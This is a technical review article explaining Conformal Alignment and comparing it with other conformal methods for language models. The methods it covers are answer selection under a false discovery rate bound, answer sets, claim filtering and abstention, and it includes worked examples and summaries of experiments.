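# Zhimei Ren's Conformal Alignment compared with other conformal methods for language models

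## How Conformal Alignment selects answers to trust

Conformal Alignment is a statistical method that selects, from a batch of AI outputs, those that people can use without checking each one. If the user sets a target of, say, 10%, then on average at most 10% of the selected outputs are bad. The remaining outputs can go to a human expert. Gui, Jin and Ren introduced the method in *Conformal Alignment* at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, and tried it on factual questions and chest X-ray reports. The three authors are listed alphabetically, with no lead author; Ren's *Publication* page stars all three names for "alphabetical ordering or equal contribution".

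In Conformal Alignment, an output is "aligned" if it meets a correctness criterion the user has chosen, such as matching a reference answer. The method treats the language model as a black box and needs no retraining. It leaves every output unchanged and only decides whether to release it, whereas other conformal methods return several candidate answers or delete doubtful claims.

### Calibration sets and exchangeability

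Conformal Alignment grew out of conformal prediction, a family of techniques that put error guarantees on the predictions of any model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with the simplest version, split conformal prediction. It needs a calibration set of examples that have known correct answers and were not used to train the model. Each calibration example gets a score that measures how badly the true answer fits the model's prediction. If the model predicts house prices, the score could be the gap between the predicted and actual price.

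Suppose there are 19 calibration examples and the user tolerates a 10% error rate. The procedure sorts their scores and uses the 18th smallest as its threshold. For a new case, it returns every answer whose score is at or below this threshold. The returned set contains the true answer with probability at least 90%, a property called coverage.

The proof is a counting argument. The true answer to the new case also has a score, making 20 in all. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, or 90%. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets it returns are then large and tell the user little.

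The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and new examples would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption, as do draws without replacement from a finite pool. If the calibration set contains trivia questions and the new batch contains medical questions, the examples are not exchangeable and the guarantee does not apply.

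### Why coverage does not carry over to selected cases

Coverage is an average over all cases, so it can be much lower among the cases someone selects. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, showed this on a set of molecules screened for activity against HIV, of which only 3% were active. They built prediction sets with 90% coverage and kept the molecules whose set contained only "active". About 80% of those molecules were inactive, and even at 99% coverage more than 35% were. The sets had the promised coverage over all the molecules, but the errors were concentrated among the few that looked active.

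Jin and Candès's remedy is conformal selection, which they developed for drug discovery and for screening job applicants. In both settings every name on a shortlist costs money to follow up, so what matters is the share of duds on the shortlist. The quantity they bound is the false discovery rate, or FDR:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of bad outputs selected}}{\max(1,\ \text{number of outputs selected})}\right]$$

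The fraction is the share of bad outputs in one selection, and it counts as zero when the selection is empty. The expectation averages it over the random draw of the calibration set and the batch. (Selective risk, the probability that an answer is wrong given that it was released, is a close relative but a different quantity.)

Conformal Alignment applies conformal selection to the outputs of generative models, and the paper's conference slides describe it that way. Gui and colleagues explain that conformal selection needs a numerical outcome, such as a binding strength, which a paragraph of text lacks. They get a number by comparing the text with a reference answer, and they work out how to train a model to predict that number when no reference exists. The statistical core and, with small adjustments, the proof come from Jin and Candès.

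### The algorithm

1. Collect reference examples, each a prompt with an expert's answer. Let the language model respond to every prompt and score each response against the correctness criterion. A response is good if its score exceeds a cutoff fixed in advance, and bad otherwise.
2. Split the reference examples at random into a training part and a calibration set of size n.
3. On the training part, fit the alignment predictor, a small model that estimates how likely an output is to be good. It may use only information that is available without a reference answer.
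4. Run the alignment predictor on the n calibration outputs and on the m new outputs.
5. Compute a conformal p-value for each new output.
6. Pass the m p-values to the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, which returns the selection.

The p-value in step 5 is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of bad calibration outputs scoring at least as high as the new one}}{n + 1}$$

The p-value is small when few bad calibration outputs scored as high as the new output. The denominator counts all the calibration outputs, including the good ones. This works because the new output can be ranked together with the n calibration outputs, with the bad ones first, from highest predicted score to lowest, and the good ones after them. If the new output is bad, p is exactly its rank divided by n + 1. Exchangeability makes every rank equally likely, so the probability that an output is bad *and* has a p-value of at most t cannot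 exceed t.

These p-values bound the probability that a candidate is bad and also has a small p-value, whereas textbook p-values bound the probability of a small value *given* that the hypothesis under test is true. Jin and Candès give an example in which a bad candidate has more than a 9% chance of a p-value below 0.05. The weaker property is still enough to bound errors in a selection.

Benjamini and Hochberg published their rule in 1995 for scientists who test many hypotheses at once. The rule sorts the m p-values, one per output, from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, where α is the target, and selects the k outputs with the smallest p-values. If the method selects every output with a p-value up to t, we should expect at most mt bad outputs among them. If it selects k outputs, that is a share of at most mt/k, which is no more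 than α when t is at most αk/m.

### A worked example

Take 19 calibration outputs and five new ones, A to E. With n + 1 = 20, every p-value is a multiple of 0.05.

| New output | Bad calibration outputs scoring at least as high | p-value | Limit at a 30% target | Limit at a 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| C | 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
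| D | 6 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| E | 12 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

At a 30% target, C is the last output within its limit, so the rule selects A, B and C. At 20%, no output is within its limit, so the rule selects none. The rule never selects only one or two of the three, because mp/k equals 0.25 for each of them, so they all enter the selection at exactly 25%.

Output A scored higher than every bad calibration output, so its p-value is 0.05, the lowest possible with 19 calibration outputs. Conformal Alignment still does not select A, because the limit for a single selection at the 20% target is 0.04. Five more calibration outputs would bring the lowest possible p-value down to 1/25 = 0.04, and A would be selected unless one of the five was bad and scored at least as high as A. Even the best alignment predictor therefore cannot fully make up for a small calibration set.

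The example also shows that whether an output is selected depends on the other outputs in the batch. At the 30% target, C is selected with a p-value of 0.15. If A and B were replaced with two weak outputs whose p-values are 0.50, C would have the lowest p-value in the batch, its limit would drop from 0.18 to 0.06, and the rule would not select it, even though C itself is unchanged. In a batch of one, C's limit would be 0.30 and it would be selected. The user therefore needs the whole batch before making any decision, a restriction that later work on one-at-a-time decisions removes.

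### What the theorem guarantees

Gui and colleagues prove that the FDR of the selection is at most α, for any language model, any alignment predictor and any sizes of calibration set and batch. The theorem has these conditions:

- Each new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, given the other new examples.
- No two predicted scores are exactly equal. A little random noise takes care of this.
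- The predicted scores stay within some finite range, as estimated probabilities always do.

The guarantee holds even with a bad alignment predictor, but a bad predictor lowers power, the share of acceptable outputs that the method selects. With large samples, power depends on how well the predictor separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, and Jin and Candès show that the best thing to predict is the probability that an output is acceptable.

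The proof is complicated by the fact that all the p-values come from the same calibration set. If that set has few high-scoring bad outputs, every p-value in the batch will be too small. The standard guarantee for the Benjamini-Hochberg rule assumes independent p-values, so it doesn't apply here. For the related task of detecting outliers, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the dependence between p-values with a shared calibration set is only positive, meaning that a larger value for one makes larger values for the others more likely. The rule remains valid under that kind of dependence. Jin and Candès first extended this argument to selection, then found a second proof that needs only exchangeability. Conformal Alignment uses the second proof.

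The bound applies to an average over many batches. A method can have an FDR of 10% if its selections contain no bad outputs in four batches out of five and are half wrong in the fifth. Empty selections count as zeros in the average, so if the method selects nothing in half of all batches, the selections it does make can contain twice the target share of bad outputs on average. The bound also does not apply to any single answer. With a decent alignment predictor, answers just above the cutoff will be wrong more often than those with the highest scores.

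Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, also point out that the share of errors in a given batch may be well above the target. They warn that a user who raises the target from 5% to 10% because 5% selected almost nothing loses the guarantee. As an alternative, they propose an upper bound on the actual share of errors that holds for every possible cutoff at once with, say, 90% probability.

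### The question-answering experiments

Gui and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 7,700 questions from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. The answers came from OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, open models from 2022 and 2023 that are now far behind the state of the art. They counted an answer as acceptable if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference answer.

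The model produced 20 answers to each question. The first was the candidate for selection, and the other 19 were used as evidence for judging it. The alignment predictor, a logistic regression in the main runs, used measures of how much the 20 answers agreed with one another and the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true. Each run had 500 test questions and 100, 500 or 2,000 reference examples. Of the reference examples, 20% were used to tune the features, 50% to train the predictor and 30% for calibration. The reported figures are averages over 500 runs.

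The realized FDR on TriviaQA followed the target closely until the target was loose enough to select every answer. Beyond that point it stayed flat at the share of all answers that failed the criterion, which was about 0.5 for OPT and no more than 0.25 for LLaMA-2. At a 5% target, power was close to zero for OPT, so the method was safe but nearly useless for that model. Power was about 0.50 for LLaMA-2, which works out to a little under 200 of the 500 questions answered without human review.

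The paper's baseline took the model's self-evaluation at face value. With a 5% error target, it kept any answer that the model rated at least 95% likely to be true. Its error rate exceeded the target on both datasets, and it still found fewer of the acceptable answers than Conformal Alignment did. The model was therefore not only overconfident; its self-ratings also carried less information about which answers were right than the scores Conformal Alignment used.

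Among predictors trained on a single feature, the best used features that measure how many words the 20 answers have in common. Similar features also did best in the X-ray experiment, where the criterion works differently. This suggests that the result isn't only due to the criterion here, ROUGE-L, which also rewards shared words.

The Conformal Alignment paper concludes that a few hundred reference examples are enough. In its tests, going from 500 to 2,000 raised power only slightly. In the worked example, 500 reference examples leave 150 outputs for calibration, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/151. At a 5% target with 500 test questions, the method must therefore select either at least 67 answers or none. The minimum is 323 answers with 100 reference examples and 17 with 2,000. LLaMA-2 could often supply 67 answers that stood out from the bad ones, which helps explain why 500 examples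 were enough. Users need a larger calibration set if their model is rarely right or they want only the few best answers.

The power figures come from older language models. Even *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025), a follow-up for questions that arrive in a stream, used LLaMA-2-13B-chat. The FDR bound also holds for a newer model, but these experiments don't show how many of its answers the method would select.

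### The chest X-ray experiment

The medical test used a small image-to-text model fine-tuned on 43,300 examples from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. A program called CheXbert gave each report 14 labels, each for one kind of observation. A generated report was acceptable if at least 12 of its labels matched those of the radiologist's report.

The FDR again stayed at the target. Power was lower than for question answering, which the paper attributes to a harder task and limited fine-tuning. One generated report described a substantially enlarged heart where the radiologist had found a normal one. The method withheld this report because its score of 0.194 was below the cutoff of 0.592.

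### How much depends on the criterion

The theorem bounds the share of selected outputs that fail the criterion, but a correct answer can also fail it. In the TriviaQA runs, LLaMA-2 was asked which club Sally Bowles works at in the film *Cabaret* and answered "Kit Kat Klub". The alignment predictor gave this answer a score of 0.505, above the cutoff of 0.388, so the method selected it. The reference answer was "KitKat", written as one word, so the two strings had no word in common and the correct answer counted as a false discovery.

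Mistakes of this kind make the reported FDR higher than the true FDR. They also reduce power, because a high-scoring correct calibration answer labeled "bad" raises the p-value of every new answer that scores no higher. Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. If the reference is "12 May 1935" and the model answers "12 May 1953", two of the three words match, so ROUGE-L is 0.67 and the answer counts as correct.

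*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) checked the same rule, ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.3, against the consensus of three human annotators on 200 answers. The rule's agreement score with the humans was 0.142, while a language model acting as judge reached 0.723. Of the answers the rule marked wrong, the annotators considered only about 40% wrong. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the rule and the judge disagreed, so the rule will do better on ordinary data, but the "Kit Kat Klub" case is clearly not unusual.

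Using a language model as judge instead of word overlap narrows the gap but does not close it. In *ECUAS$_n$* (2026), people and a language model both graded answers to the same 455 TriviaQA questions. The small model Qwen3.5 4B had an error rate of about 34% when the language model graded its answers and 30% when people did. Which method of measuring confidence ranked best also sometimes depended on whether people or the language model did the grading.

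The X-ray criterion requires only 12 matches out of 14, so a report can get any two observations wrong and still count as acceptable. A hospital that sets a 1% target would limit the share of reports with three or more wrong labels, which is probably not what its doctors would take "99% reliable" to mean. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert's labels can differ from those of human evaluators, and they suggest using human labels instead. This would be practical if a few hundred reference examples are enough, since experts would grade those outputs only once. The bound would then apply to the experts' judgment.

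## Returning several answers or removing doubtful claims

Gui and colleagues contrast Conformal Alignment with two earlier methods that change what the user receives. Conformal Language Modeling returns a set of candidate answers that probably includes an acceptable one. Conformal factuality returns a single answer after deleting its doubtful claims. Both handle one question at a time, so they don't need a batch. Gui and colleagues object that users cannot tell which answer in a set is right, and that deleting claims makes answers vaguer.

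### Building a set of answers

Split conformal prediction compares every possible answer with a threshold, which is easy with ten possible labels and impossible with free text. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, instead draw answers from the language model until the set they have collected looks good enough:

1. Sample a new answer.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is below a first threshold. The estimate is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, adjusted for length.
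3. Discard it if its word overlap (ROUGE-L) with an answer already in the set is above a second threshold.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if a confidence score for the whole set reaches a third threshold. The score can be as simple as the quality of the best answer so far.
5. If the loop has not stopped, go back to step 1, up to a limit of 20 draws.

The thresholds have to be set from data because the chance that a draw is acceptable is unknown and differs between questions, and the draws are not independent. If each draw independently had a known 30% chance of being acceptable, seven draws would be enough for 90% coverage, because the chance of seven failures in a row is about 8%.

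### Calibrating three thresholds at once

Ordinary conformal prediction sets its one threshold by ranking calibration scores, but a single ranking can't set three thresholds. Quach and colleagues use Learn Then Test, a general calibration procedure from 2021. For each combination of thresholds, it tests the hypothesis that more than a share ε of the resulting sets would contain no acceptable answer. The procedure runs the sampling loop on the calibration set, counts these failures, and computes how likely so few would be if the true failure rate were ε.

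With 100 calibration prompts and ε = 20%, a combination tested on its own at a 5% significance level passes with up to 13 failures. If the true failure rate were 20%, the chance of 13 or fewer failures would be 4.7%, and the chance of 14 or fewer would be 8.0%. Ordinary conformal prediction would allow 19 failures.

Testing hundreds of combinations this way would pass some bad ones by luck. Quach and colleagues therefore use part of the calibration set to find and order promising combinations. They test these in turn on the remaining examples and stop at the first that fails, which keeps the chance of passing any bad combination at or below δ. Of the combinations that pass, they choose the one with the best balance of small sets and few wasted draws. If none passes, the method returns no sets, which can happen when the model rarely finds an acceptable answer in 20 draws.

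The result is a high-probability guarantee, a bound that holds for all but a fraction δ of possible calibration sets:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\mathbb{P}\big(\text{the set contains an acceptable answer} \mid \text{calibration set}\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is over new questions, and the outer one is over calibration sets. With ε = 20% and δ = 5%, at least 95% of the calibration sets a user might collect give coverage of 80% or more. Conformal Alignment's FDR bound is an average over calibration sets, so it gives less protection against an unlucky one. With its added protection, Learn Then Test is also stricter about failures, as the example shows, and it assumes independent draws from one source, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

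Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA questions. Over 100 trials, the average failure rate stayed at or below the target on all three tasks. On TriviaQA, scores based on the model's probabilities gave sets that were, on average, less than half as large as those from a baseline that only counted draws. For the reports and summaries, the baseline and a method that scored each set by its best answer gave sets of similar size, but the baseline wasted more draws.

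### Which answer in the set is right?

To test how usable the sets are, Gui and colleagues ran Conformal Language Modeling on TriviaQA with LLaMA-2-13B-chat. When asked what tennis players call losing two sets 6-0 ("a double what?"), the method returned a set containing only the correct answer, "bagel". For the name of the brothel in *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, the set contained the correct "chicken ranch", but also "miss monas", "miss mona's" and "miss monas bordello". More than 40% of sets had at least four distinct answers, and for nearly 30% of questions, less than a fifth of the set was acceptable.

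These figures somewhat overstate the confusion. The brothel set has four entries but only two different answers, because the duplicate filter kept three versions of one name. The 30% presumably also includes sets with no acceptable answer, which the guarantee permits for a share ε of questions. The objection is still sound, because the guarantee applies to the set and not to whichever answer the user picks from it. Sets suit people who can easily check the candidates, such as a radiologist choosing between draft reports.

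An extension in Quach and colleagues' paper partly answers the objection. It splits every answer in the set into sentences, scores each sentence, and marks those above a fourth threshold, also set by Learn Then Test. With probability at least 1 − α, every marked sentence is correct, again for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. A doctor could rely on the marked findings even if no report in the set is entirely correct.

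The extension does not help with the brothel question. Quach and colleagues left TriviaQA out of this experiment because its answers are too short to split. They also judged sentences by word overlap, with a ROUGE-L cutoff of 0.4, so a finding can pass even if it contradicts the radiologist's. For example, "There is a pleural effusion" scores 0.8 against "There is no pleural effusion".

Coverage can also be uneven across questions. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) compared a single cutoff with one that adapts to the question's difficulty, estimated from how much the sampled answers varied and how a verifier model rated them. On TriviaQA, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a 75% target, the single cutoff had 74.9% coverage overall but only 56.7% in the worse-covered of two groups of questions. The more cautious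 version of the adaptive cutoff raised coverage in that group to 74.6%, while the average set grew from 1.08 to 1.32 answers. Sets this small give users few answers to choose between, although 75% is a low target.

On GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, returning sets of answers added very little. At a 95% target, a baseline that returned one answer per problem already had 96.4% coverage overall and 86.5% in the worst of five difficulty groups. Ye and colleagues' smaller adaptive sets averaged 2.35 answers and raised coverage in the worst group only to 88.5%.

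### Deleting doubtful claims

The method in Mohri and Hashimoto's *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) returns a single text, which avoids the problem of choosing among several answers. Suppose the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born, and the reference answer is "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". The answer "Kentucky" is less specific but correct, because the reference entails it.

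A short answer such as "Kentucky" can represent a huge prediction set that nobody has to write out. The set consists of all statements that entail "Kentucky", including those that name a particular town or farm in the state. The reference belongs to this set exactly when the answer is correct, so a guarantee that the set contains the reference also guarantees that the answer is correct. A vaguer answer, such as "the United States", represents a larger set and is safer. An empty answer is always correct because it contains no claims.

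Mohri and Hashimoto make answers less specific by deleting parts of them. In one of their examples, the answer puts Lincoln's birth in Idaho, gives his job and adds what he was best known for. Deleting the Idaho claim removes the error, although the reader no longer learns a birthplace. The procedure has these steps:

1. GPT-4 splits the answer into sub-claims, single statements that someone can check separately.
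2. GPT-4 writes five alternative answers to the same question and counts how many of them contain each sub-claim. The count is the sub-claim's score, and GPT-4's stated confidence breaks ties.
3. On the calibration set, people label every sub-claim true or false. Each calibration question then has a required cutoff, the lowest one that removes all its false claims.
4. With n calibration questions, sort the required cutoffs and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
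5. In a new answer, delete every sub-claim that scores below this cutoff. GPT-4 merges the rest into a text.

Steps 3 and 4 apply split conformal prediction, using the required cutoffs as scores. The whole remaining text is therefore correct with probability at least 1 − α, by the same counting argument.

This guarantee is strict because a single false claim makes the whole text count as wrong. But it holds only on average over questions and calibration sets, whereas Quach and colleagues give a high-probability guarantee. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions into halves for calibration and testing, the share of correct texts varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

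They checked GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets by hand. Filtering raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% on FActScore, which asks for short biographies, from 78% to 93% on NaturalQuestions, a set of Google queries, and from 75% to 95% on MATH, which contains competition problems. Filtering kept about half of the sub-claims on FActScore and three quarters on NaturalQuestions. On MATH, deleting about a tenth of the sub-claims was enough to raise the share by 15 points.

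### How much of the answer is left

Filtering makes answers vaguer. GPT-4's original answer about the name "John Estes" listed four people, and the filtered one described only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. Some of this loss is intended, since the original contained falsehoods. But the filter also deletes true claims whenever their scores are no better than those of false ones.

The loss was larger in a bigger test. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to several thousand medical questions. At a 90% target, Mohri and Hashimoto's scores kept 24% of the claims on average. Cherian and colleagues then trained a weighted mix of four confidence scores to keep as many claims as possible, and it kept 39%. Changing the weights also moves the calibrated cutoff, so they derived how the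 cutoff responds and accounted for this in training.

Their other remedy is to weaken the guarantee when a strong one would remove too much of the answer. When asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a four-sentence answer. A 90% guarantee would have required deleting nearly all of it, but a 63% guarantee kept almost everything. The method picks a level for each question to try to keep at least 70% of the claims, and most levels in the medical test fell between 50% and 85%. The levels are calibrated, so among answers with a stated level between 70% and 80%, the share with no false claims is also between 70% and 80%.

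This is a good response to the criticism about vagueness, because users get a fuller answer and know how far to trust it. It doesn't make the answer more reliable, though, and a patient may have little use for medical advice with a 63% chance of containing no error. "Correct" is also a loose term in this test, because GPT-3.5-Turbo itself judged the claims against reference answers that were often written by language models.

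Cherian and colleagues also calibrated the original filter on Wikipedia biographies to allow at most three false claims per text, and found that its error rate varied with how often people viewed the subject's page. Adapting the cutoff to page views evened out the error rate by keeping fewer claims about obscure people and more about famous ones. Ye and colleagues' adaptive answer sets use the same statistical technique.

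### When claims depend on each other

A math solution can stop making sense if a step is deleted, whereas a biography can usually lose a sentence without damaging the next one. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) describe a solution that finds the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the two expressions equal. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deleted the second expression but kept the step that uses it.

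Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require every remaining step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps kept before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps rely on which, and the filter can keep a step only if it also keeps everything that step relies on. The calibration works as before, but with this stricter definition of "correct". On MATH problems, the method reached 90% correctness while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The original filter missed its targets under this definition.

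The steps the new filter keeps are also a more useful starting point than those the old filter keeps. GPT's error rate on the problems was 28% when it answered from scratch. It fell to 10% when GPT completed solutions that the new filter had cut at a 5% error target, but only to 26% with the old filter's output. Still, at a 10% error target, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained a correct final answer, the same rate as with the old filter. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions, which need them most.

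### Empty answers, shifted data and distractors

Empty texts count as correct, so a filter can reach its target by deleting everything. If it meets an 80% target but returns nothing for 40% of questions, as many as a third of the texts it returns can contain a false claim. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted empty texts separately. At high targets, the filter kept few true claims and often returned nothing, even though the models had reference material for every question.

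They then broke the assumption that calibration and new answers are exchangeable. When they calibrated on Mohri and Hashimoto's labeled GPT-4 answers and filtered answers from the small model Qwen3-4B, correctness fell below the target, most clearly on MATH. A company that switches to a new language model but keeps its old calibration set could also fall below its target.

In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new answers with plausible falsehoods, and correctness dropped sharply. Adding falsehoods to the calibration set helped only if there were enough of them. With 25% of true claims replaced in the new answers but only 10% in the calibration set, correctness stayed far below the target. Replacing 25% in both brought correctness up to the target, but the filter returned many more empty texts because the scores did not separate the falsehoods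 from true claims. The falsehoods were unusually hard to detect because the researchers kept only those that a language model labeled as text it might have written.

### Choosing a whole answer instead of cutting one

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns either one unedited answer or a refusal. It is an alternative to claim filtering and, despite the paper's title, does not return sets of answers. In the experiments, the model writes 20 drafts, and another language model rates its confidence in each claim. A draft's score is the product of its claims' ratings, so a single doubtful claim can give the whole draft a low score. The method drops drafts that score below a calibrated cutoff and picks at random from the rest, with a refusal always among the options.

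The refusal has a fixed weight of 10% before any drafts drop out, so the method refuses 10% of the time if all 20 drafts pass the cutoff, 53% of the time if only two pass, and always if none pass. The method guarantees that the returned text contains a false claim with probability at most α, averaged over questions and calibration sets, with refusals counted as correct.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared posterior sampling with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On MATH, the filter left many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. Posterior sampling lost less, and among the problems it answered, the share of complete and correct solutions rose as the target became stricter.

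For biographies, however, the language model that judged usefulness preferred the filtered texts when refusals were included. The biographies that posterior sampling returned were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim than the filtered ones. If the model has little information about a person, all 20 drafts may contain an error, and posterior sampling can then avoid a false claim only by refusing. A filter can still keep the few correct facts.

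## Conformal abstention and selective generation

Selective prediction lets a model decline questions it would probably get wrong. Conformal Alignment does this for a whole batch at once. Most other methods set one threshold on a confidence score in advance and apply it to each question as it arrives. They also either release an answer unchanged or withhold it, but they bound different error rates. One of these rates can be 5% even when half of the released answers are wrong.

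### Agreement among sampled answers

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, measure a model's confidence by how well its answers agree. The model gives its most likely answer and then ten more, drawn at random. The score, called the match count, is the number of these ten that mean the same as the first answer, as judged by the language model itself. A version that needs less computation puts all ten answers in one prompt, asks how many match, and averages the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This "expected match count" can be fractional. If the score is below the threshold, the system replies "I don't know".

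The threshold comes from conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of average loss. Here the loss is 1 if the system answers and is wrong, and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. With n calibration questions, the procedure takes the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of calibration questions answered wrongly}}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With a 5% target, the system may answer at most four of the 99 calibration questions wrongly. Adding one error in case it also gets the new question wrong makes at most five errors among 100 questions. By the same counting argument as for coverage, the chance that the new question is one of the errors is at most 5%. The full proof also requires that errors never increase as the threshold rises, which is true here because a higher threshold only turns answers into refusals.

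Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues bound the marginal error rate, which is the probability over all questions that the system answers and is wrong. They describe it as the expected proportion of hallucinations "in the responses", which sounds like the share of wrong answers among those given, but their formula divides by all questions, including the declined ones.

They tested the method with Gemini Pro. Temporal Sequences is a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, given where witnesses saw them during the day, and the model's answers are often long. At a 5% target error rate, the system declined 33% of these questions using the expected match count and 61% using the baseline, the answer's log-probability. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the baseline did better. At a 10% target, the system declined 54% of questions with the baseline and 65% with the expected match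 count. With the plain match count, it declined every question, because that score takes only whole values up to ten and even the answers that all ten samples agreed with included too many errors.

In the same TriviaQA runs, the system with the expected match count answered about 35% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 7.1% of all questions, so about a fifth of its answers were wrong. This doesn't violate the 10% bound, which counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, but a user who read "10% error rate" would probably have expected at most 10% of the answers given to be wrong.

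### Marginal error rate, selective risk and FDR

The following invented cases separate the marginal error rate from selective risk and from FDR. The last two assume batches of 100 questions.

| Case | Marginal error rate | Selective risk | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a batch of 1,000 questions, the system answers 100 and gets 50 of them wrong | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Two batches are equally likely: one releases a single wrong answer, the other 99 right ones | 0.5% | 1% | 50% |
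| Every output is bad, and the system releases one answer in one batch out of ten | 0.1% | 100% | 10% |

A system can lower its marginal error rate by answering fewer questions, just as a claim filter can reach its target by returning empty texts. The marginal rate is useful to an operator who cares about the total number of errors, but someone reading a released answer needs to know the selective risk, which is the error rate among the questions the system answers.

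FDR weights every batch equally, whereas selective risk weights every released answer equally. In the second case, a batch with one answer therefore counts as much toward FDR as a batch with 99.

Gui and colleagues prefer FDR partly because no method can keep selective risk below a target if every output is bad. Releasing any output then makes selective risk 100%, whereas FDR stays low if the method releases nothing from most batches. They also point out that selective risk, as a ratio of two averages, doesn't capture how the numbers of errors and selections vary together. Finally, an earlier method for bounding selective risk searched a grid of thresholds and split the permitted failure probability among them, which can make it too cautious.

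The impossibility argument also supports the opposite conclusion, because in the table's last case everything the user receives is wrong, and 100% describes this better than 10%. The complaint about caution applies to one method, and newer methods avoid the problem. The choice of measure matters less in large batches with many selections, because the share of errors varies little from batch to batch and the two measures nearly agree.

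A high-probability bound on selective risk also avoids the impossibility, because the bound may fail for a fraction δ of calibration sets. A system that should release nothing will release something only if its calibration set is in that fraction. For all other calibration sets, selective risk stays below the target as long as new questions come from the same source as the calibration data.

### Selective generation

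Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, give a bound of this type. They call their error measure FDR-E (E for entailment), but by their definition it is selective risk with entailment as the correctness criterion.

Lee and colleagues accept an answer if it entails the reference answer, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto accept an answer if the reference entails it. Lee and colleagues' test therefore penalizes vagueness. It rejects "Kentucky", Mohri and Hashimoto's example of a correct answer about Lincoln's birthplace, because "Kentucky" doesn't entail the town in the reference. The test can also accept answers with added falsehoods. For example, an answer that names the town and adds a wrong birth year passes because it still entails the reference.

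Entailment labels need human annotators, so Lee and colleagues also developed a version that learns from unlabeled examples. These have reference answers, but nobody has judged whether the model's answer entails them. An existing entailment classifier makes that judgment. A conformal procedure first uses the human-labeled examples to set the classifier's cutoff so that its rate of labeling errors has a known bound, and the final guarantee accounts for this rate. The method assumes that the examples humans label are chosen at random. If annotators labeled only the easy questions, the guarantee would not apply.

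This version can also combine several confidence scores, each with its own threshold. In tests on Natural Questions, with GPT-3.5-Turbo and an open model, it met the desired error levels and declined fewer questions than the baselines.

### COIN's comparison with Conformal Alignment

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also bounds selective risk with high probability and compares its method directly with Conformal Alignment. COIN uses an existing uncertainty score and needs no alignment predictor. For each candidate threshold, it counts the calibration answers that pass and how many of these are wrong. From these two counts, it computes an upper limit on the true error rate using the standard Clopper-Pearson bound (1934). This limit is the highest error rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. COIN starts with a strict threshold, loosens it while the limit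 stays below the target, and keeps the loosest threshold that meets this condition.

The scan has to start at a threshold that enough answers pass. If only one answer passes, the upper limit on the error rate is 95% even if that answer is correct. To meet a 15% target, at least 19 answers must pass, even if all of them are correct.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, COIN reached a power of 0.85 with Qwen2.5-14B at a 15% target, compared with 0.49 for Conformal Alignment. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, which they believe makes Conformal Alignment reject many correct answers.

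With the same scores and calibration data, however, COIN should select fewer answers than Conformal Alignment. If 100 calibration answers pass a threshold and the target error rate is 15%, COIN accepts the threshold only if at most eight of them are wrong. Conformal Alignment allows 14 wrong calibration answers if its batch of new outputs is as large as the calibration set and 100 of those outputs also pass.

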